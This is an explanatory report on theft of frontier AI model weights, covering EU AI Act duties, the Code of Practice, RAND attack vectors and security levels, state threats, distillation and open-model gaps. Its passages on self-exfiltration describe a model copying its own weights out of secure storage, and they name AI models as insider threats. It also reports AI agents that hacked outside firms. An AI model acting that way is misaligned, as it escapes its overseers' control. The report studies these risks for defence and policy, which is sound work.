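# Theft of AI Model Weights as a Source of Systemic Risk

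## What weight theft is and why EU rules treat it as a source of systemic risk

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Weight theft, also called exfiltration, means copying those numbers out of the developer's control without permission. Anyone who has an advanced model's weights and the code that runs it can use the model without the developer's safeguards or knowledge. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to protect them, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do so.

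### Why a copy is enough

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers. The program converts a user's text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In simplified form, each layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is its input, W and b are its weights, and f is a simple fixed function. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment, appends it to the text and starts again. Training searches for values of W and b that make these predictions good, which takes huge amounts of data and many thousands of specialised chips. After training, the program reads these values but does not change them.

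Someone who has the weights can run the model without the training data or the machines that trained it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A thief also needs enough chips to hold the weights in memory, as well as the code, which skilled engineers might be able to rebuild because many models are variations on public designs. Without a data centre, a thief cannot serve a frontier model to thousands of users, but anyone able to steal one may well be able to rent the machines.

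Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer chooses which version to publish and can test it first, whereas a thief takes whatever is on the server. That might be a "helpful-only" version, which developers keep for testing and which has few or no safeguards.

Most leading commercial models run on machines under the developer's control. A criminal who misuses such a service by sending it requests does not obtain the weights, and the developer can block a request or close the account. Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, without taking the weights. A spy who steals algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and know-how behind a model, still has to use them to train a model.

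### The binding duty and the voluntary Code

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources". Both duties appear in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*, which also gives the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a large impact that can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who drafted the relevant part of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

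Article 55 does not mention weights or theft. *Recital 115* is more specific, but it is an explanatory paragraph that guides interpretation of the Act and is not binding on its own. The European Commission's text of the recital states that protection should take account of accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and model theft, and that "securing model weights" could contribute to it. Neither passage sets a test for what is "adequate".

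The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills much of that gap. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool that adds no obligations to those in the Act. Companies that sign can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while those that neither sign nor follow a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the one that deals with theft. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed, so any duty they have comes from the Act alone.

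Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, although models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission takes a company's commitments in the Code into account when it sets the amount. The first cases may concern hacking by AI agents rather than weight theft. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that investigations of the two companies could open as early as December, over agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms.

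### Where theft stands in the Code

Appendix 1.3.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists thirteen features of a model or its surroundings as potential sources of systemic risk. Item 6 is "vulnerability to model exfiltration (e.g. model leakage/theft)" and item 7 is "lack of appropriate infrastructure security". The glossary defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination with others.

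Theft is not among the four risks in Appendix 1.4 that every signatory has to assess. Those are:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

A signatory therefore asks how much the possibility of theft raises the risk of, say, a biological attack, and whether that risk is still acceptable once theft is taken into account. Under this approach, a theft that costs a company billions but gives nobody a dangerous ability would not count as a systemic risk.

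The glossary defines exfiltration more broadly than the everyday meaning of theft. The definition covers unauthorised access as well as transfer, and it extends to the model's "associated assets". It also includes cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

### From a stolen copy to large-scale harm

Most safeguards against a model's dangerous abilities depend on the model running on machines that the developer controls. The examples in Measure 5.1 of the Code include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, training that makes it refuse certain requests, and access for vetted users only. The filters are separate software that a thief can leave out, and the developer can no longer vet who uses the stolen copy. The copy still refuses requests, because that training is part of the weights, but a thief can train it further until it complies. Samwald and colleagues count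 such "fine-tuning attacks" among the pressures that safeguards should withstand. Withstanding them is harder when the attacker has the weights and can make unlimited attempts with nobody watching.

Once a model is stolen, its developer also cannot monitor how the thief uses it. Under Measure 3.5, signatories gather information about how people use their models, for instance by logging inputs and outputs, recording breaches of the rules of use, or watching the hidden reasoning that a model writes before it answers. None of this information reaches the developer from a thief's machines, so the first sign of misuse might be the damage it causes.

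The developer also loses the ability to recall the model. Measure 4.2 commits signatories to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model as necessary if a risk turns out to be unacceptable. A developer that offers the model as a service may only need to switch it off. This does not stop a stolen copy, which also keeps any flaw that the developer later fixes in the official version.

Finally, the copy can spread. A thief can sell it, share it, publish it or have it stolen in turn, at almost no cost per copy. This step matters most to the claim that the risk is systemic, because it takes the model from one unauthorised user to many. It is also the least certain step. A government that stole a model to gain an advantage would have good reason to keep it to itself, and the danger would then come from how that government used it.

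The consequences of theft depend on the model's abilities. If the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or find and exploit software flaws at scale, theft makes that help available to people the developer would have refused. The link to loss of control can be more direct. A model that copies its own weights to an outside machine is beyond its developer's reach, so the theft and the loss of control may be the same event.

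Appendix 1.2.2 adds six "contributing characteristics" that help signatories judge whether a risk is systemic. They are meant for risks, not sources of risk, but they can also be applied to weight theft, which fits some of them better than others.

Of the characteristics of systemic risk, irreversibility fits weight theft best. Undoing a theft would mean finding and deleting every copy, which is hard after a secret theft and practically impossible after publication. The thief's lead over others shrinks as newer models appear, and defences may improve, but the stolen model keeps all its abilities. Asymmetry, meaning that a few actors can cause disproportionate harm, fits nearly as well, since one insider or a small team could be enough.

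The speed criterion fits some harms better than others. Publishing a stolen model takes little time and cyberattacks could follow quickly, whereas a biological weapon would still require materials and laboratory work. An undetected theft gives the thief a head start in either case. The risk plainly grows with the model's capabilities, and one copy could contribute to several of the four specified risks at once. Reach is the criterion that fits poorly, because a model in wide commercial use already has millions of users before the theft, while the stolen copy may begin with one.

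### What signatories commit to

Commitment 6 of the Code addresses theft. Signatories undertake to protect their models and physical infrastructure throughout the model's life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. They first define a Security Goal (Measure 6.1), a statement of which attackers their security is meant to stop. It must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" and take account of their models' current and expected capabilities.

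The glossary defines non-state external threats as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the attack. These attackers already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the target at the start. Insider threats include disgruntled employees, infiltrators, accidental leaks and AI models themselves.

States are not named, but they seem to fall under "other expected threat actors", which leaves the company to judge first whether to expect them. A developer must plan for a foreign intelligence service if it expects one to try to steal its weights. Otherwise, it could write a Security Goal that falls well short of covering the strongest attackers, but it would then have to defend that choice to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

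Appendix 4 holds the security measures themselves, in five groups.

| Group in Appendix 4 | Examples |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, rules on removable media, regular software updates |
| Protection of unreleased weights | A register of every device that holds a copy, alerts on copying to unmanaged devices, encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
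| Hardening of interfaces | Approval only for necessary people and software, with a check at least every six months; security reviews of code; limits on output rates |
| Insider threats | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for running models |
| Assurance | Outside security reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, a team that responds to alerts |

Limiting output rates is a simple defence that works because weight files are so large. If an interface can release no more than one megabyte per second, extracting two terabytes through it takes about 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. Another measure is confidential computing, in which the chip processes data inside a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read. The words "as appropriate" qualify this measure, as they do the outside reviews and simulated attacks. Signatories may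 also phase measures in as their models become more capable, or replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, provided they justify the change.

They give that justification in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. Under Measure 7.3, the report sets out the Security Goal, the security measures in place and how they meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance. The one example of guidance is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND that ranks attackers and defences on five levels. Signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. If weights leak in a serious breach, the company must submit an initial report within five days of learning of its model's involvement.

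Commitment 6 has one large exemption. It does not apply if "the model's capabilities are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little from stealing what a better free model already offers. The exemption widens each time someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. It is unclear whether it covers a model that is weaker than the best open one overall but better at, for instance, finding software flaws, because the commitment sets no test for such cases.

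### What changed after the third draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) set a firmer security standard than the final text. Commitment II.7 of the draft would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". SL3 is the middle of RAND's five security levels. Signatories would also have had to meet higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, as specified in the draft's detailed measures. The final text includes no RAND level and cites the RAND report only as an example of guidance.

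The final text retreats less from the draft than it appears to, because its glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Every Security Goal must therefore still cover insiders and the ten-person, €1 million operation. That minimum is close to the draft's description of the relevant attackers as "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries". However, signatories no longer have an external standard for their defences or explicit encouragement to reach the levels above it.

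The draft also had a broader scope, covering unreleased algorithmic insights, training data and training code as well as the weights. Commitment 6 refers to models and their physical infrastructure, and the specific protections in Appendix 4 focus on the weights.

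## The case for protecting weights against states

SL3, the RAND security level that the Code's drafters removed, would not have been enough against a capable state. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines SL3 as the protection needed to stop criminal groups and insiders, and reserves two higher levels for intelligence services. This RAND report is the main technical source for the view that leading developers should also protect their weights against governments. There is good evidence for what that view assumes states can do, but its claims about what would follow a successful theft are mostly forecasts.

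### How RAND judged attackers and defences

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people, including 14 from frontier AI companies, six national security specialists from government and six experts from the security industry. The others were insider-threat specialists and independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. The researchers also searched academic, commercial and government sources for attacks that had worked in practice.

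From this material they compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if there was public evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to non-public cases. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38.

The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer crime: running unauthorised code, misusing login credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth covers weaknesses particular to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software. The other four, which go well beyond hacking over the internet, are gaining access to isolated networks or intercepting signals, entering buildings, compromising suppliers,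 and recruiting or blackmailing staff.

For each vector, the researchers then estimated the chance that an attacker of a given class would succeed, on a scale from 1 (at most 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Each score refers to one operation against an average technology company with basic security. Success means making progress towards the weights, not necessarily obtaining them. The scores reflect a rough centre of opinion after several rounds of comments and workshops. They are not true averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of exact numbers.

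Criminal groups and insiders score 5 on only two of the 38 vectors. Standard operations by leading intelligence services score 5 on nine, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states score 5 on 20. Nine vectors in the score table are likely infeasible for everyone except states, although the report's text gives the number as eight. Placing a spy among a company's job candidates, for example, scores 1 for criminals, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one.

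The scores also help determine which security level each defence belongs to. A defence goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it counters. Defences against bribery therefore start at SL3, and defences against planted job candidates start at SL4. Each level includes all the defences from the levels below it.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Main measures added at the matching security level |
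|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: multi-factor authentication, minimal access rights, regular software updates, standard commercial security products |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
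| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Up to $1 million | SL3: interfaces that hinder copying, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
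| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

The Code's minimum for outside attackers closely matches OC3, except that the budget is in euros instead of dollars. Both also cover insiders. A developer could therefore meet that minimum and still be vulnerable to a state operation with ten times the people and money.

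States can do more than the budgets suggest. Intelligence services can also intercept communications and give their agents legal cover, and they reuse tools they have already paid for, so the next operation costs much less than the first. According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a company that detects one can fix the weakness it exploited, but repeated attempts still improve the attacker's odds.

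### Why companies may not reach SL5 alone

RAND (2024) judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. A major obstacle is that weights are safest on a network with no outside connection, but developers make money by letting customers use their models over the internet. The report recommended new hardware that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers, much like the devices banks use to work with encryption keys without revealing them.

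Nevo and colleagues wrote that developing and installing the critical measures might take "e.g., five years", which would mean about 2029. They gave this figure as an illustration, without a calculation, and doubted that companies would start without outside pressure. The definition of SL5 is also cautious. It describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, whereas systems at the lower levels "can likely" stop their attackers.

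The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but split over the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, protection against states requires much less than RAND's benchmarks suggest. If the second is right, a company could fully implement SL5 and still lose its weights. Public evidence cannot easily settle this, because the best state operations stay secret. The public record may therefore understate the threat, but the secrecy also makes the high scores for states hard to check.

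### States have the means and probably the motive

The best-supported part of the case is that states have the means to steal weights. The evidence Nevo and colleagues collected includes a report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Intruders have breached Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies despite their heavy investment in security.

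States' motive for stealing weights is a reasonable inference. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while an OC4 operation costs at most about $10 million. A government that wants a frontier model but cannot build one quickly, or at all, would find theft cheap even if most attempts failed.

Some writers go further and argue that foreign intelligence services are already inside the companies. An article in War on the Rocks (2025), an American defence publication, describes AI labs as strategic sites that rival intelligence services are targeting. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that all the leading US labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders cannot verify this judgement about secret activity, and it would be true even if China had only one informant at each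 company and no weights. Nevo and colleagues cite leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, which show that weights can get out but not that a state can take them.

### What a state would gain

Because of how models work, a state that copied one could remove its safeguards, as any thief could. The claim that theft would also erase the lead of the country that built the model is more contentious.

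*After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts China roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier. Stealing the newest American model would close that gap at once for that model. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, claims that China could "rapidly adapt" stolen models to its own ends. But a country with weaker research or fewer chips would fall behind again when the next model appeared, unless it stole that one too.

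The gap might stay closed if the stolen model could itself do AI research. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes the theft of a "superhuman automated researcher". Besides using the model's existing capabilities, the thief could use it to make better models. Anthropic writes that developers increasingly use AI to help train new models, which supports the direction of the forecast. But the forecast holds only if automated researchers greatly speed up progress and the thief has enough chips to run many of them.

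To preserve a lead, a government would have to secure both the weights and the people who know how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the methods behind a model, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of methods could cut its computing needs to roughly a third. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about intelligence gathered from people, including employees who accidentally reveal too much.

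### Why a lead has to be secure before it can pay for caution

The strategic case for security is also about safety, because a developer that is well ahead can delay its next model while it tests the current one and fixes the problems it finds. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that every month of lead matters for this reason and that a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution.

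Suppose a developer is eight months ahead and pauses development for three months to work on safety. If its lead is secure, it resumes five months ahead. If a rival steals the model on the first day of the pause and can build on it just as fast, the developer resumes three months behind. A well-executed theft may go unnoticed for years, so the developer might not know whether one had happened. A cautious government would have to plan as if the model had been stolen, and the lead would then give the developer no time for safety work even if nobody had stolen anything.

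Developing models faster would not preserve a country's lead if a rival could steal each one as it appeared, because the rival would gain the same capabilities without paying for training. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, similarly argues that trillions of dollars of investment would be wasted if China could steal the weights or the key methods.

Aschenbrenner and Harjas draw different conclusions from this shared premise. Aschenbrenner argues for securing the labs so that the United States and its allies can win. Harjas argues that it makes no sense for America to let the labs push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. Harjas's conclusion is stronger if theft is likely and security would take years, because every advance made in the meantime may also be an advance for China. It is weaker if China would soon reach the same capabilities without stealing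 anything, because a pause would then give up a real lead.

Anthropic argues that a large lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety, and that the United States and its allies could lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months. It wants to protect that advantage by stopping distillation and the evasion of chip export controls, from which it stands to gain commercially. Weight theft could undo the same advantage.

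It is uncertain how developers would use a secure lead. Security against theft would let a company slow down with less risk of losing its lead, but would not give it a reason to do so. The company might equally use the time to get further ahead of its domestic competitors.

### Theft and agreements to limit AI

Poorly secured weights could also undermine agreements between states. A reader's comment on *Contain and Verify*, an online essay about the endgame of US-China competition, summarises one of its proposals as a "mutual containment" treaty. Under the treaty, both countries would limit their AI development and be able to check that the other complied.

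Inspectors would find it easiest to check things that are large and hard to move, such as data centres, chips and power supplies. These can reveal a big training run, but they are much less useful for finding a stolen model, which needs no training run and can be stored on a drive in a desk. A government that gave up building a certain kind of model would have to consider that the other side might already hold a copy of one, and worry about third countries and criminal groups that had signed no agreement. The commenter argues that a real commitment to stop superintelligence would ultimately have to bind everyone on Earth, and each theft increases the number of parties who could break it.

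The premise that theft could undermine a treaty limiting frontier AI has the least evidence behind it. No such treaty with verified limits is in force, so nobody has seen one fail because of theft. A limit on new training would still have some value after a theft, since the thief would be stuck with the abilities of the stolen copy unless it secretly trained that copy further. Tight security also makes verification harder. Inspectors cannot check a site that admits no outsiders, so a treaty would need a way to let them confirm what a developer was doing without giving them a chance to copy the model.

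### Rival states or rogue groups

A strategy based on deterrence would give weight security a different main purpose. Suppose each great power threatens to sabotage any foreign project that nears a decisive advantage. The threat works only if each side can see roughly how advanced the others' projects are. Some spying would then make the situation more stable, and a project that suddenly became impossible to spy on might look like an attempt to gain that advantage.

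This kind of deterrence does not work on terrorists and criminals, because they have no large AI projects to threaten. A government that relied on deterrence would therefore make keeping weights from rogue groups its first priority. SL3 would help considerably with that, since OC3 includes criminal syndicates and well-resourced terrorist organisations, but preserving a lead over China requires SL4 or SL5.

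Protecting weights against states conflicts less with deterrence than it seems to. Deterrence requires states to know about each other's progress, but they don't need each other's weights for that. A developer could in principle be open about how capable its models are while guarding the weights closely. A state that steals weights can also end up arming a rogue group if it guards its copy badly or passes it to an ally. Keeping models from terrorists may therefore require some protection against governments too.

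### What governments could contribute

Most American proposals assume that companies cannot or will not reach the highest levels of security on their own. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The article in War on the Rocks compares these labs to private nuclear facilities and considers disclosure rules and after-the-fact oversight far from sufficient.

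The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, describes the industry's underinvestment in security against states as a market failure (IFP, 2025). A company that isolates its weights slows its own research and makes its products less convenient, while much of the damage from a theft would fall on other people. A competitor that spends less on security can release its models sooner.

Of the government's possible contributions, intelligence would be the hardest for companies to replace. CSET wants the US government to share with AI developers what it knows about threats. IAPS proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects government systems, extend its existing industry partnerships to the developers and data centres that hold frontier weights. Participation would be voluntary, and the agency would help detect and analyse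 attacks.

Governments could also pay to develop technology that is not yet usable. IAPS recommends research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware, and a small pilot project to measure the cost of running models under advanced security. IFP proposes work on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. It wants the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to give companies better techniques for auditing their code, which can run to billions of lines at the leading labs. Its goal is "optionality", meaning that the country could move to SL5 if necessary without requiring every developer to work under those conditions now.

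A company may still not use the help. RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors and found that a working regime needs capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The EU already has a version of each in the AI Act and the Code. It is less able to offer intelligence support, because national security remains the responsibility of its member states and the AI Office has no intelligence agency to call on.

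## The case that stolen weights add less risk than is feared

Protecting weights at SL4 or SL5 is expensive, and its value depends on how much a theft would add to dangers that exist anyway. A thief who could get similar abilities elsewhere, or who could do little with the weights alone, would gain less than advocates of strict security assume.

### Free models already offer much of the same ability

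A thief gains only the capabilities that the stolen model has and the best open-weight model lacks, since anyone can get the open model for free and run it without safeguards. The Code's exemption for models weaker than an open one rests on a version of this argument. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) support the argument's factual premise in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, although the paper is about competition between developers. They judge the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

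If a stolen model led the field when it was released, the thief's advantage over someone with a free model is about the number of months by which open models trail the best commercial ones, minus the stolen model's age in months. For example, if open models trail by eight months and the stolen model is three months old, the thief gains about five months. The advantage is temporary, because a free model should catch up with the stolen one after those five months.

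Current estimates of g are mostly below eight. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available commercial model had first matched each open model's score on a general index. The best open model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average for 2026 based on a different index.

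Hacking ability seems to lag further. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on long simulated attacks against whole networks. The best open model trailed the frontier by four months on the short tasks and by almost seven on the attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for a newer open model.

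| Estimate | What it covers | Open models trail by | Gain from stealing a three-month-old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model in December 2026 | 3 months | Almost none |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 1 month |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | 1–4 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 3–4 months |

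Open models may be further behind closed ones than scores on public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

Free models can already do serious damage, so a criminal who has one has little reason to break into an AI company. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

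However, all four estimates in the table compare open models with models that customers can use. A thief inside a developer's network might take an unreleased model, in which case a is negative. If open models are three months behind, stealing a model two months before its release would put the thief five months ahead of open models. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

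A few months' lead over free models can be enough to do some kinds of harm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke through in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, as a thief would try to do. An attacker with such a model could break into many networks before a free equivalent appeared. AISI regards that period as time for defenders to prepare, and a theft would take it away.

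The argument also assumes that developers will keep publishing strong models. If they stopped, g would grow every month and a stolen model would hold its value for longer.

### Distillation as a substitute

A rival that can buy a model's answers may not need its weights. The main evidence is a September 2026 advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

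The alleged methods are fairly simple. The companies sent requests through intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, spread them over many providers to avoid detection, and shared subscriptions bought in bulk. They also collected the reasoning that models write out before answering. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development work and conclude that it made their models much quicker and cheaper to build.

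According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI lists the models' releases in August and September 2025. DeepSeek cannot have used either model to train the original version of R1, which came out early that year. The advisory's dating may be careless, and the discrepancy does not undermine the allegations against the other five companies.

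China rejected the US distillation advisory within a day. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress in AI to self-reliance. Stan wrote that the ministry did not address the claims about individual companies or the technical account, and knew of no rebuttal from the companies. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, later reported that China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

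If the agencies are right, Chinese developers have a way to copy American abilities without a break-in. The agencies state that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, so its performance gives some idea of how well this works. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. It did worse at hacking when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, whose title describes the result for offensive tasks, suggests that distillation may be the reason. Moonshot may instead have had less computing power for training, and the results of one model are not enough to settle the question.

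Distillation will probably work less well for dangerous abilities. A distiller can collect only the answers the service gives, so if the developer's filters block requests for attack code, no attack code enters the new training data. Outsiders can't query an unreleased model at all. The developer can also subtly alter the answers it sends to suspected distillers to make them less useful, as the agencies recommend, but none of these obstacles hinders someone who has the weights.

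Distillation is therefore a good substitute for theft if a rival wants a competitive coding assistant, but a poor one if it wants the abilities the Code is most concerned with. It may also help keep open models close to commercial ones, because some of the companies accused of distillation publish their weights. If American developers stopped distillation, open models might fall further behind, which would make stolen weights more valuable.

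### Know-how may be the bigger prize

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that certain algorithmic insights are in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model, because a thief can reuse them in each new generation of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Stealing it before publication would not have given a thief a model to run, but the thief could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

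Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the study in July 2026, basing it on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. It identifies 44 attack vectors, most of which come from RAND's earlier work on weights. Six are new, such as exploiting former employees and poisoning training data so that a model leaks secrets. The experts thought even amateurs could use some of these vectors, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

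The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of sensitive information and a programme against insider threats, and begins to restrict how people work. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how the whole organisation operates.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because a company cannot keep them all on a few servers. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the problem "not intractable". Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge among teams so that few people, and at the highest levels nobody, can give away everything.

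If methods are worth more than weights and leak more easily, companies have reason to protect their methods as well, but not to weaken security for their weights. In RAND's framework, protection for insights builds on suitable protection for the underlying weights. Someone who steals weights can also work out some of the methods behind them. Stolen weights are useful at once, while stolen methods are useful only to those who have the chips, data and engineers to train a model.

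### Computing power limits some thieves more than others

A thief still needs chips to run the model. Two terabytes of weights would fill at least 20 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. Renting 20 chips at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost $1,440 a day. At that rate, $1 million, the upper limit of an OC3 budget, would pay for almost two years. This hardware would run a single copy of the model, which could handle only a limited number of tasks at once.

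Some attacks need only one copy of a stolen model. An intrusion into one of AISI's simulated networks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85 at the developer's list prices. A thief would probably pay more, because a developer can spread the cost of its machines over many customers, but the cost would still be small for organised crime.

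Computing power matters more to a state that wants to use a stolen model throughout its economy or for AI research. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. With the same model, China could therefore run perhaps a seventh as many copies as the United States. This gap makes it less likely that one theft would erase an American lead, but it offers little protection against a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which would require far fewer copies.

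### Strict security has costs of its own

Even if theft is dangerous, the drawbacks of preventing it might outweigh the benefits. Some experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted leaned towards this view. At ISL4, a company would restrict its researchers' foreign travel, review what they publish and require them to report relationships. At ISL5, it would end remote work on protected methods, bar staff from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and perhaps house people on site. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different projects, so these rules would slow their work, presumably including their work on safety.

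The experts largely agreed on the facts and generally did not dispute that security was both necessary and costly. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs for a particular organisation, partly because of their professional backgrounds. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states.

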